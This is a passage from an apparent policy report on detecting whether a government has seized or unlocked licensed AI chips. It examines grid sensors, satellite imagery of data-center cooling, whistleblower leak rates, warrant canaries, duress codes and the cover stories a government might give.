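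Storing the data jointly would make old readings harder to falsify. If every meter signed its readings and immediately sent copies to several countries, a government that seized a site in June could not rewrite the site's May records. Falsifying one meter's readings would also make them disagree with those of the meter upstream. But a government that controlled every meter in the chain could falsify all the readings consistently from the start. Few states would be likely to share such detailed grid data, since an enemy could use it to choose targets.

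Foreign governments could instead try to measure the grid without the host government's help. The research network FNET/GridEye already has sensors on local power lines across North America that record voltage and frequency, the rate at which the current alternates. *Measurement-Based Assessment of Decadal Inertia and Primary Frequency Response Trends* (2026) uses their data to study sudden losses of power plants. A foreign embassy could perhaps house a similar sensor. The host government would find the frequency hard to fake because it is nearly the same across a connected grid.

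One data center has little effect on a large grid. The data-center loss of July 2024 raised the grid's frequency, according to *Data Center Oscillation Isolation and Grid Support* (2026), but that loss was almost 19 times the entire load of the 80 MW site and 94 times the load of 10,000 chips. The repeated power swings from training might spread farther than a single drop in load. In the simulations in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), the same total load caused much stronger swings across the grid when it came from larger data centers. None of this work shows that a distant sensor could identify a particular site, let alone determine whether its chips had licenses. A site with its own generators could avoid using the grid, although it would still give off heat that a satellite might detect.

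## What satellites can and cannot see

Almost all the electricity a data center uses ends up as heat, even if the site generates its own power. The equipment that removes the heat usually stands on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph it without the host government's permission. These images could help outsiders find a site where a government has moved diverted chips. Outsiders could also watch a known site for soldiers and trucks. But if engineers unlocked chips indoors, satellite images would show almost no sign of it.

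### Estimating power from cooling equipment

The research institute Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories rarely have. They then work from the cooling equipment to the chips:

1. They identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans in images with a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better.
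2. They estimate how much heat each unit can remove from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using a model based on the specifications of hundreds of products.
3. They multiply this by the number of units and divide by an allowance for heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the IT power, the electricity available for computing.
4. They divide the IT power by the power one chip needs, including its share of the server and network.

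The cooling capacity of one Google building in Omaha was estimated at 210.5 MW from its seven cooling towers, which have two fans each. This almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives the whole site 237 MW of IT power and the computing capacity of about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Other estimates are less exact. Epoch AI's cooling model gave 77 to 118 percent of the comparison figure where one was available, but the analysts had partly tuned the model on those cases. They expect 80 percent of their IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

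For the illustrative 80 MW site, a factor of 1.4 either way gives a range of 57 to 112 MW. Removing 10,000 chips would cut the load by 16 MW to 64 MW, which is still within that range. The method also relies on the cooling units, which would remain on the roof after the chips had gone, so it estimates how much computing a site could support rather than how much it is doing.

### Optical, radar and thermal images

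Optical satellites take ordinary daylight photographs. According to L3Harris (2023), which makes satellite sensors, analysts can tell types of vehicles apart and see crowds in images at 30 centimeters per pixel, but they cannot make out a single person unless the person casts a distinctive shadow.

Radar satellites send out their own pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. They can show vehicles and new structures, but not heat or anything under a metal roof. Space42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, owns five radar satellites with 25-centimeter resolution, according to Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*. Jewett (2026), in *Iceye’s Fifth Generation SAR Satellite Built for 11cm Resolution*, reports that the Finnish company Iceye has announced a satellite designed for 11-centimeter resolution.

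Thermal satellites measure heat, which could show whether a site's cooling equipment is working. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images that show which chillers and substations are active.

| Satellites | Finest detail | Coverage or speed |
|---|---|---|
| Vantor (optical) | 30 cm | Image available 13 minutes after an announced shot, in a demonstration |
| Planet Labs (optical) | Medium and high resolution | Most of the world's land once a day; high-resolution images usually available within hours |
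| Sentinel-2 (optical, free) | 10 m | Frequent images, useful for spotting cleared land and new buildings |
| Space42 (radar) | 25 cm | Day and night, in all weather |
| SatVu (thermal) | 3.5 m | Scenes of 16 square kilometers; up to 20 visits a day from a planned constellation |

*Earth observation operators push to deliver satellite images within minutes* (Werner, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Vantor delivered imagery in 13 minutes. The company later said it had shown it could get images to Ukraine's military within seven minutes of a request, according to the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il. These are best cases, because the satellite in the 13-minute demonstration was already passing over the venue, and a newspaper would probably not get the same priority as an army.

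SatVu's figure of 20 visits a day, reported by DataCentreNews UK, depends on satellites the company has not yet launched. Thick cloud also blocks the heat radiation that its sensors measure, although SatVu promises monitoring "regardless of weather".

### Finding an unknown site

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how small a site has to be before satellites stop being useful for finding it. The loads below assume about 1 kW per chip, excluding power for cooling.

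| Size in H100-equivalents | Load | Cooling equipment outside | Would satellites find it if nobody hid it? | If someone hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes | Possibly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | No | No |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No | No |

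The limit at 10,000 comes from the cooling equipment. A site that size fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, where a cooling tower would stand out. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 43 percent of larger buildings. A government with diverted chips would therefore do better to put them in a large existing building, where cooling towers would attract no attention.

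The 10 MW threshold is based mainly on the results of a data-center classifier that Joshua Clymer released in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every sampled site above 10 MW and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to establish a sharp cutoff, because a classifier that detected half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 percent of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold depends on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

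Searching a whole country for a data center is harder than recognizing one in a picture. If a classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000 (a hypothetical rate), a search of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States would produce about 5,900 false leads. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* warns that analysts may be unable to find even very large sites without already knowing where to look. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI they can house tens of thousands of AI chips.

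Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly 15 percent of what chipmakers had delivered. Koopmanschap and Barten apply the same percentage to a later total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would put about 3 million at the mapped sites. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

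These percentages do not measure how well satellites would find a secret site, because Epoch AI often starts from news stories, company announcements and other databases. Its researchers learned from The New York Times about Amazon data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A government hiding chips would try not to provide such leads.

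Sales records can set a rough upper limit on how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million unaccounted for. With governed chips, keyholders might know exactly how many were missing, and so roughly how much cooling to look for. But if a government split 10,000 chips among 625 hosts, as in the earlier example, each group of 16 would need far too little cooling to stand out.

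### Watching a known site

Two case studies by the Federation of American Scientists show how satellite images can help check a company's claims about construction when analysts already know the location. In Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, the data-center company Khazna announced a 100 MW project on October 15, 2024. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before supported its claim to have broken ground. On April 21, 2025, Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations. The steel didn't seem to be nearing completion until around August, though Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

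Satellite monitoring could give early warning if a government built a new site for diverted chips. At Ajman, construction yards were visible more than five months before the announcement, though nobody could have told from them that a data center was coming. Monitoring would give no such warning if a government moved the chips into an existing building.

The other case study covers xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. The company had a permit for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The photographs that exposed the violation came from an airplane, which a government could keep out of its airspace. Estimates of the site's capacity based on its cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with an expected 300 MW.

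Satellite images would show a change of control at a data center less clearly than they show construction. The Federation of American Scientists notes that parked vehicles may be the only visible sign of activity at a finished data center, and these show little more than that staff are probably there. Armored vehicles or a roadblock at the gate would reveal more, especially if they stayed for days. But a government that wanted to avoid attention could send unmarked vans and leave the usual guards outside.

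Trucks removing servers would be visible for less time. In an illustrative case, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 eight-chip servers, and each truck carries 50 servers, so the move takes 25 truckloads. If trucks are loaded one at a time and each takes an hour, the government could finish in five nights, working five hours a night. Daylight photographs would miss all of it. A radar satellite that passed once at a random time during each ten-hour night would have a 97 percent chance of catching at least one truck over the five nights, but that truck could be mistaken for an ordinary delivery. The 20 sample chips needed for laboratory work would fit into three servers, which one van could carry.

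### Chips unlocked indoors

Satellite images cannot show which chips in a building have valid licenses. If fifty teams of engineers were unlocking chips inside, outsiders might notice more cars in the parking lot, but a repair or an upgrade would look the same.

Thermal images could reveal chips still running after every license at a site had expired. Electricity records could do the same, but thermal images do not depend on the government's meters and could also detect chips powered by on-site generators. They would not reveal unlocked chips while the government kept them switched off.

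This use of thermal images remains largely unproven. SatVu's example is a Bitcoin mine in Texas, and the company gives no error rates. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal monitoring of data centers as a subject for future research.

### Clouds and waiting for a new picture

Even an obvious seizure might not be photographed at once. If cloud hides a site on 60 percent of daily passes (an invented rate) and cloud cover is independent from day to day, the average wait for a clear optical image is 2.5 days, and there is a 22 percent chance of getting none in the first three days. Cloud often lasts for days, so the real risk of a long wait would be higher. Radar works through cloud but cannot show colors or heat.

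Someone who wants a new high-resolution image may also have to order it and wait for the operator to schedule it around other customers' requests. The Federation of American Scientists says older images are easier to obtain and recent ones can cost several thousand dollars each. Its Ajman study includes no high-resolution image taken between November 16, 2024, and April 3, 2025. That gap of 138 days is several times longer than a government would need to complete a seizure with a 30-day delay window.

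### Blackouts in the Iran war

The war that began on February 28, 2026, shows how quickly commercial satellite images can become public and how easily the supply can stop. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026), on March 2 CNN published images of a damaged operations center in Kuwait where six American service members had died, before the Pentagon released details of the strike. Four days later, Planet Labs, whose images many journalists used, began holding back new images of the region.

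| Date in 2026 | What Planet Labs did |
|---|---|
| March 6 | Held new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 4 days |
| March 11 | Extended the hold to 14 days and added all of Iran |
| April 4 | Withheld images indefinitely, going back to March 9 |
| By July 4 | Restored access to about 250,000 images |

Planet had normally released its high-resolution images within hours, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The company said it imposed the first delays to keep adversaries from using its pictures to attack the United States and its allies. Shakil (2026) reported in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* that the April order followed a US government request to all satellite imagery providers. Vantor said the government had not contacted it, but it applied its own restrictions.

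Access to satellite images returned slowly. Кенер (2026), in *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране*, reported on July 4 that Planet had restored images taken since March 9. The oldest had been unavailable for up to 117 days. Apollo Mapping, an imagery reseller, told customers in an October notice, *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that for six months it had been unable to deliver high-resolution images of some areas, including places in Europe and North America. Those areas had since shrunk considerably.

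The table below applies these delays to a hypothetical seizure in which a satellite takes a clear picture of soldiers at the site on day 3 and analysts publish their findings 2 days after the picture is released.

| Hold on images | Published | 3-day delay window | 30-day delay window | 180-day delay window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 5 | 2 days too late | 25 days left | 175 days left |
| 4 days | Day 9 | 6 days too late | 21 days left | 171 days left |
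| 14 days | Day 19 | 16 days too late | 11 days left | 161 days left |
| 117 days | Day 122 | 119 days too late | 92 days too late | 58 days left |

A delay also makes the first reports less certain. After a missile killed about 175 people at a school in Minab, Iran, reporters established from satellite pictures that the weapon was a precision one, and worked out from videos which missile it was. In GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at the investigative group Bellingcat, says that findings need more careful qualification without recent images. Reporters covering a seizure might have to report "unexplained activity" at a data center for two weeks.

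Critics doubted that military security explained the whole restriction. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told Columbia Journalism Review that a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the pictures for targeting. He guessed that the indefinite hold was meant more to prevent embarrassing revelations about the war. A government that had seized chips could also cite security to keep pictures of the site private, and outsiders would find that claim just as hard to judge.

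### Who can hold images back

American satellite companies need a federal license, which since 1992 has allowed the government to order them to withhold images for national security. The government has never formally used this power, known as shutter control, but it has found other ways to get the same result. When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, it bought exclusive rights to images of the country from the only commercial satellite with one-meter resolution, for at least $1.9 million, according to KeepTrack.

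Other restrictions followed in later wars. Planet and Vantor (then called Maxar) limited or delayed images of Gaza in 2023. In May 2024, Ukraine announced an agreement with unnamed satellite companies to limit images of its territory. In 2025, the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US had bought for Ukraine's use. In the 2026 war, European authorities also delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American diplomatic request, according to Kelevitch.

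These precedents suggest that whether satellite pictures were published would depend on which government seized the chips. The United States could ask American satellite companies to withhold pictures of a data center on its own soil, and they would have reason to agree, since the government is their largest customer. A small country without its own satellites would have much less influence over them. If it seized American companies' chips, Washington might even want the pictures published.

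Other suppliers can fill some of the gap. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of places that American companies had stopped covering, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). In May, The Washington Post documented damage to 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites. Its reporters started with 128 images from Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free Sentinel-2 images.

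That method would be less useful for a seized data center. Sentinel-2's 10-meter pixels can show a destroyed building but not a truck at a loading dock. Governments with spy satellites could see the truck without commercial images, but they would still have to decide whether to reveal what they had seen.

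## Reports from staff, keyholders and suppliers

If a government moved servers out of a data center at night, the officials who ordered the move, the technicians who unplugged the machines and the drivers who took them away would know about it, even if no satellite had passed overhead. Any of them could warn the keyholders, perhaps before any license ran out. The warning's usefulness would depend on what the person had seen and could prove.

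### Who would know

| Who | Would know about | Could show | Might not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site staff | Open seizure, unlocking on site, diversion | Photographs, access logs, IDs of missing chips | Whether the chips still need licenses |
| Chip engineers | Unlocking | The method, altered firmware | How many chips the government plans to free |
| Soldiers and police | Open seizure | Their orders, the time and place of the raid | What the chips are for |
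| Lawyers and officials | Open seizure, coercion | A draft decree or secret order | Whether anyone carried it out |
| Keyholders | Coercion | Threats, a record of what they signed | Where the chips are |
| Manufacturer's staff | Altered firmware | The signed file | Who will install it |
| Equipment suppliers | Diversion, laboratory work | Orders for cooling units or laboratory tools | The customer's purpose |

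*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains a similar list for secret AI projects. The list also includes finance and procurement staff, who might notice purchases that match no declared site.

Outsiders could check some of this evidence without trusting the person who supplied it. If an employee leaked altered firmware, anyone with the manufacturer's public key could confirm the signature was genuine, and engineers could load the file onto their own chip to see whether it removed the license check. If someone supplied a list of missing device IDs, keyholders could request attestations from those chips the same day. A soldier's story or a photograph of an empty rack would need support from other evidence, which takes time to gather, and a leaked decree would show at most what the government intended.

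The number of people involved also varies by route. In an illustrative case, unlocking involves 230 people: 30 in the laboratory that studies the 20 sample chips, and 200 in fifty unlocking teams of four. An open raid might involve several hundred soldiers and employees, most of whom had no say in it. Coercing keyholders might involve only a few dozen people, but they would include the victims, who have the most reason to talk.

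The laboratory's engineers would probably come from a small field. One hardware-security academic told Baker and colleagues that perhaps a handful of American groups do very good research on attacking hardware, and that the groups all know each other. Inspectors might therefore be able to contact most of the specialists and give each a chance to report. Contacting them would not help if a government had secretly trained its own engineers.

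### The chance that someone talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. Grimes wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings. The model assumes that everyone involved is trying to keep the secret, that each person has the same small chance of exposing it in any year, and that a single leak, deliberate or accidental, is enough. For a group of constant size, the formulas are:

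φ = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>

L = 1 − e<sup>−tφ</sup>

Here N is the number of people, p is each person's chance of exposing the secret in a year, t is the time in years and L is the chance that the secret has come out by then.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals, assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did:

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p, per million |
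|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance program that Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Suppose 1,000 people know about a circumvention attempt that lasts 90 days (0.247 years). At the lowest of the three rates, φ is 0.00408 and L is about 0.001, so the chance of exposure is about 0.1 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other periods and for the highest rate.

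| Time since the attempt began | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | At the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 90 days | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| 180 days | 0.2% | 10.2% |

For the 30 people in the laboratory, the chance of exposure over a full year would be 0.7 percent even at the highest rate.

### Why the rate may be wrong

Grimes's lowest rate is probably too low, because the PRISM estimate counts the entire 30,000-person staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), and Grimes acknowledges that far fewer would have known about the program. If only 300 did, p would be 100 times higher, and the chance of exposure in the 90-day example would rise from 0.1 percent to 8 percent. Grimes deliberately used large headcounts to give the imagined conspirators the best possible odds of keeping their secret.

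The sample could also bias the rate in the other direction. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out and that nobody can count the secrets that never did. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers published their work in medical journals, which a government unlocking chips would be unlikely to do. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers was a conspirator. But they worked for the institutions involved, so their cases are still relevant to employees who discover an unlocking project by chance.

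Grimes's own examples don't fit the assumption that one leak is enough. Frederic Whitehurst, the FBI scientist who exposed the forensic scandal, wrote hundreds of letters to superiors between 1992 and 1997 before the problems became public. Outsiders might likewise not believe reports from several people in a seized data center.

Even if most large secrets come out eventually, they may not come out soon. Ross notes in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that investigations can be slow and that people who share a secret have reasons to stay quiet. Hagen cites the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. In the earlier case where engineers unlock 10,000 chips in 20 days, a leak on day 21 would be too late.

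Grimes's model also has a mathematical problem, because it uses φ, the chance of at least one leak in a year, as if it were the average number of leaks per year. Since φ can't exceed one, the model's chance of exposure within 90 days can't rise above 22 percent, even with a million people who are all likely to talk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) runs the model in weeks instead of years. For about 887,000 drug-company employees, the weekly version gives an even chance of exposure after 11 weeks, and the yearly version after about 37. Grimes's earlier *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size but left this problem in place. The problem makes almost no difference to the 90-day example, because leaks among 1,000 people are so rare at the lowest rate.

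The assumption that everyone wants to keep the secret is the least suitable one for an open seizure, because employees whose workplace soldiers have just taken over never agreed to keep it. If leaks are independent and φ is replaced with a true average, a 0.28 percent chance of each person talking per year, or about one in 360, would give 1,000 people an even chance of exposing the attempt within 90 days. That rate is almost 700 times Grimes's lowest. It seems modest for people sent home by soldiers but would be high for a small team of vetted engineers in a military laboratory.

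### How long state secrets have lasted

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, provides a check on the model. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and stayed secret from the public for roughly three years. With those numbers, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 70 percent chance of exposure. But most of the workers did not know what they were building, so far fewer people were keeping the secret. The project did leak to Soviet intelligence, which had sources inside it, so a rival government may learn of an attempt long before the public does.

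Later nuclear programs also stayed partly hidden for years. According to *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development*, a dissertation published by RAND, the programs it examined used coordinated deception involving thousands of people. American officials knew that the countries wanted nuclear weapons but not how much progress they had made.

Insiders have still provided some of the best evidence. The US National Academies judged that human intelligence, such as a leak from someone who knows, is the surest way to find a hidden store of nuclear weapons or material. Their examples include high-level defectors from Iraq and North Korea, as well as Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex. A British newspaper published Vanunu's photographs in 1986, more than 25 years after construction at Dimona began.

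*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has the most detailed figures on how quickly insiders report. It covers 30 whistleblowers in governments and companies, drawn at random from lists of well-known cases between 1978 and 2020. At least 67 percent first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it. The wrongdoing lasted a median of three years in the 19 cases where it was continuing and had a known end date.

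A report made within a year could still come up to nine months after a 90-day window had closed. Half of the whistleblowers went first to someone inside their own organization, though at least 83 percent eventually went outside it. A technician in a seized data center who complained to a manager might alert only the government that had seized it.

These figures probably make whistleblowing look faster and more reliable than it is, because every whistleblower in the sample succeeded in reporting. Beri and Baker could not include people who stayed silent, and they acknowledge that famous cases may be unusual. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four received death threats. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it.

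### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect employees who report their employer to the authorities, so they help much less when the authorities themselves break an agreement.

A 2019 EU directive forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of certain EU laws. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act itself. But the directive leaves national security to the member states and does not override their rules on classified information. The AI Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defense or national-security purposes. A technician who revealed that an EU government had taken over a data center for its army could fall outside both laws.

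California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report safety risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies. The law now covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out most data-center technicians. The danger must also be catastrophic, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It would be hard to show that a seizure met that standard before anyone had used the chips. As a state law, SB 53 also cannot permit anyone to disclose federally classified information.

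Proposals in Congress would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect AI employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill and extending them to contractors, who do much of the work in data centers. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also contains whistleblower protections.

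In August, Sayidali and colleagues wrote that the defense bill gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. Other AI legislation has struggled in Congress. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Laws that protect people who warn about national security do not allow them to release classified material. Under a 1998 law, employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then to the intelligence committees in Congress. If they gave the same classified information to a foreign keyholder, prosecutors could charge them under the Espionage Act, as they charged Snowden in 2013.

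An agreement on governed chips could require each member state to legalize reports to foreign keyholders. A government ready to break the agreement might ignore that promise too, so a whistleblower might need refuge in another country. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Beri and Baker propose S visas, which the United States grants to foreign witnesses and informants.

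### Warrant canaries

A government can forbid a company or keyholder to reveal that it has received a secret order. A company can get around this with a warrant canary, a regularly published statement that it has received no such order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers have to infer why.

Riseup, an email provider based in Seattle, published a canary about every three months. In November 2016 it failed to publish a new one, and users began to suspect a secret order. Three months later, in February 2017, Riseup confirmed that it had received two sealed warrants from the FBI, along with a gag order that had kept it from updating the canary.

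If keyholders publish weekly statements, the first missed one would come an average of 3.5 days after a secret order. Keyholders would also miss statements because they forgot or were on vacation. If each of five keyholders innocently missed one week in 50, there would be about five missed statements a year. Two keyholders would miss the same week about once every five years, provided their reasons were unrelated. If signing requires three of the five keys, a host government that already controls one needs two more, so two missing statements in one week would deserve an urgent check.

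The canary's legal weakness is that a government might order the keyholder to keep publishing it. American courts have not publicly settled whether such an order would violate the constitutional right to free speech. They could also treat stopping publication as a breach of the gag order. In 2015 Australia made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to reveal that a certain kind of warrant for journalists' phone and internet records does or does not exist. This rules out a canary for those warrants. Keyholders in five countries would be subject to five sets of rules, and some governments would act without waiting for a court ruling.

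A canary also fails if the government obtains the key that signs it, or if software publishes it automatically. Including the day's news in each statement would prove that nobody wrote it in advance, but not that the keyholder was acting freely.

### Duress codes

A duress code lets someone signal danger while seeming to obey. For example, a keyholder could have two passwords. Both would produce a signature, but the second would also send a hidden alarm to the other keyholders.

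A signal that someone is acting under duress is useless if the people receiving it ignore it, as British intelligence learned during the Second World War. The Germans captured Huub Lauwers, a Dutch radio operator working for the British, in March 1942 and forced him to keep transmitting to London. He left out the security check that agents used to show they were free. The British ignored the omission and kept sending people and supplies, and the Germans captured about 50 agents.

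The harder design question for governed chips is what the duress password should do. If it produces an invalid license, the chips will reject it, and the person making the threats will know within minutes. If it produces a valid one, the government can use the chips until the license expires. A seven-day license for 10,000 chips would give it 1.68 million chip-hours. A one-day license would cut that to 240,000, but would work only if short licenses were common enough not to arouse suspicion.

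The alarm also has to reach someone the government hasn't coerced. A government that had coerced enough keyholders could load the signed licenses directly onto the chips and send nothing to the other keyholders. One remedy would be to have chips accept only licenses with proof of entry in a log kept in several countries. The log's operators would then see the alarm, but someone would have to carry the proof to any chips cut off from the network.

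If the system's design is public, the government will know that duress codes exist. It could demand both passwords or threaten to hurt the keyholder's family if anyone raised an alarm. Keyholders could also enter the duress password by accident. Five keyholders who each signed once a day would enter 1,825 passwords a year, so making this mistake once in every 1,000 entries would cause almost two false alarms a year. Under a gag order, a duress code is also legally riskier than a canary, because the keyholder actively sends a message.

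### Interviews and intelligence

Regular in-person meetings could help people who cannot safely send a message. Baker and colleagues warn that ordinary secure communication does not protect someone who is under video surveillance or using a compromised computer. They suggest that a state send relevant employees on regular visits to a building that the inspectors control. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that a whistleblower's would not stand out. Inspectors could ask the employees whether their work matched what the state had declared.

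With monthly visits, an employee who discovered an unlocking project would wait about 15 days on average for the next visit. A missed visit would also be a warning. Companies as large as AWS, with around 100,000 employees, could send only the most relevant people, and a government might try to keep anyone who knew about the project from being sent. If the government seized the chips openly, it would probably stop the visits.

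Proposals for verifying AI agreements treat these methods as important but offer little evidence of how well they would work. Drawing on existing research and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence among six ways to verify an agreement. They rate the effectiveness of all three as "unclear". Their main worry is that a state could limit a violation to a small group of loyal, closely watched people.

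Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, likewise warn that secrecy and small teams could defeat whistleblower programs. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among eight ways to deal with secret AI projects, but describes the ranking as informal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, says that people working on forbidden AI projects may come forward because they fear the technology themselves. That motive may be weaker among engineers who are only unlocking chips. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87 percent of their cases, but they studied only people who had spoken up.

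Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. These figures show how many people might know about a large training project, but not how many would report it. Seizing or unlocking chips could take far fewer people than a training project, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce how many engineers AI development needs.

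The clearest evidence that insiders will report in large numbers comes from finance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their information, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, according to Scher. Beri and Baker report that it received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people. They cite an estimate of 30 to 50 staff for sorting the tips, or roughly 500 to 830 tips per person. An office for governed chips with a similar backlog could have a genuine warning for weeks before anyone read it. It would also have trouble funding rewards from penalties, since a government that had seized the chips would be unlikely to pay a fine.

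National intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages and break into computers without the host government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from such agencies. But other countries may find it hard to check what an agency tells them.

Interviews and inspections could provide more open confirmation if the host government allowed them. Scher lists lie detectors as a possible tool but notes that scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but no country has ever demanded such an inspection.

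## Whether the evidence would be believed and made public

Outsiders who learn that a government is seizing or unlocking governed chips have to convince other people, and someone has to make the evidence public. Either step can fail even if the other succeeds. In April 2007, Israel's intelligence chief told the White House about a secret reactor in Syria. American officials accepted the evidence, but the public got no official account for another year. Russia's troop movements were publicly visible before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and War* says there was little agreement about what they meant.

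The open-seizure scenario described earlier allowed 7 days to confirm the first sign and 5 to publish it. Both figures could be far too low if the government has a good excuse or if the people who know decide to keep quiet.

### Cover stories and ways to test them

A government's explanation only has to be believed until the chips are unlocked. In the earlier example, engineers with a tested method unlock 10,000 chips in 20 days.

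| Cover story | What it would explain | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance or an upgrade | Silent chips, trucks, lower power use | Suppliers know of no such work; the chips stay silent after the stated end date |
| Network or power failure | Silence from the whole site | Neighbors are still online; the cooling equipment is hot; nobody brings license requests by hand |
| Cyberattack | A disconnected site, no visitors | No other victims or samples of the malicious code; outside experts may not examine any machines |
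| Emergency powers | Soldiers, new managers, secrecy | The government blocks heartbeats although the emergency gives it no reason to |
| Lost or broken chips | Chips that never report again | Losses far above the usual rate; no wreckage, police report or insurance claim |

A network failure would not convincingly explain a long silence, because offline licenses do not depend on the site's own connection. A cyberattack would be a more believable explanation, because a careful operator might respond to one by disconnecting the site for two weeks and refusing to plug in equipment from outsiders.

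A government that uses emergency powers to take over the chips admits the takeover, so only its purpose is in dispute. Outsiders would waste time arguing about whether the emergency was real. They could instead ask the government to let the chips keep reporting, and a government that meant to obey the rules would have little reason to refuse.

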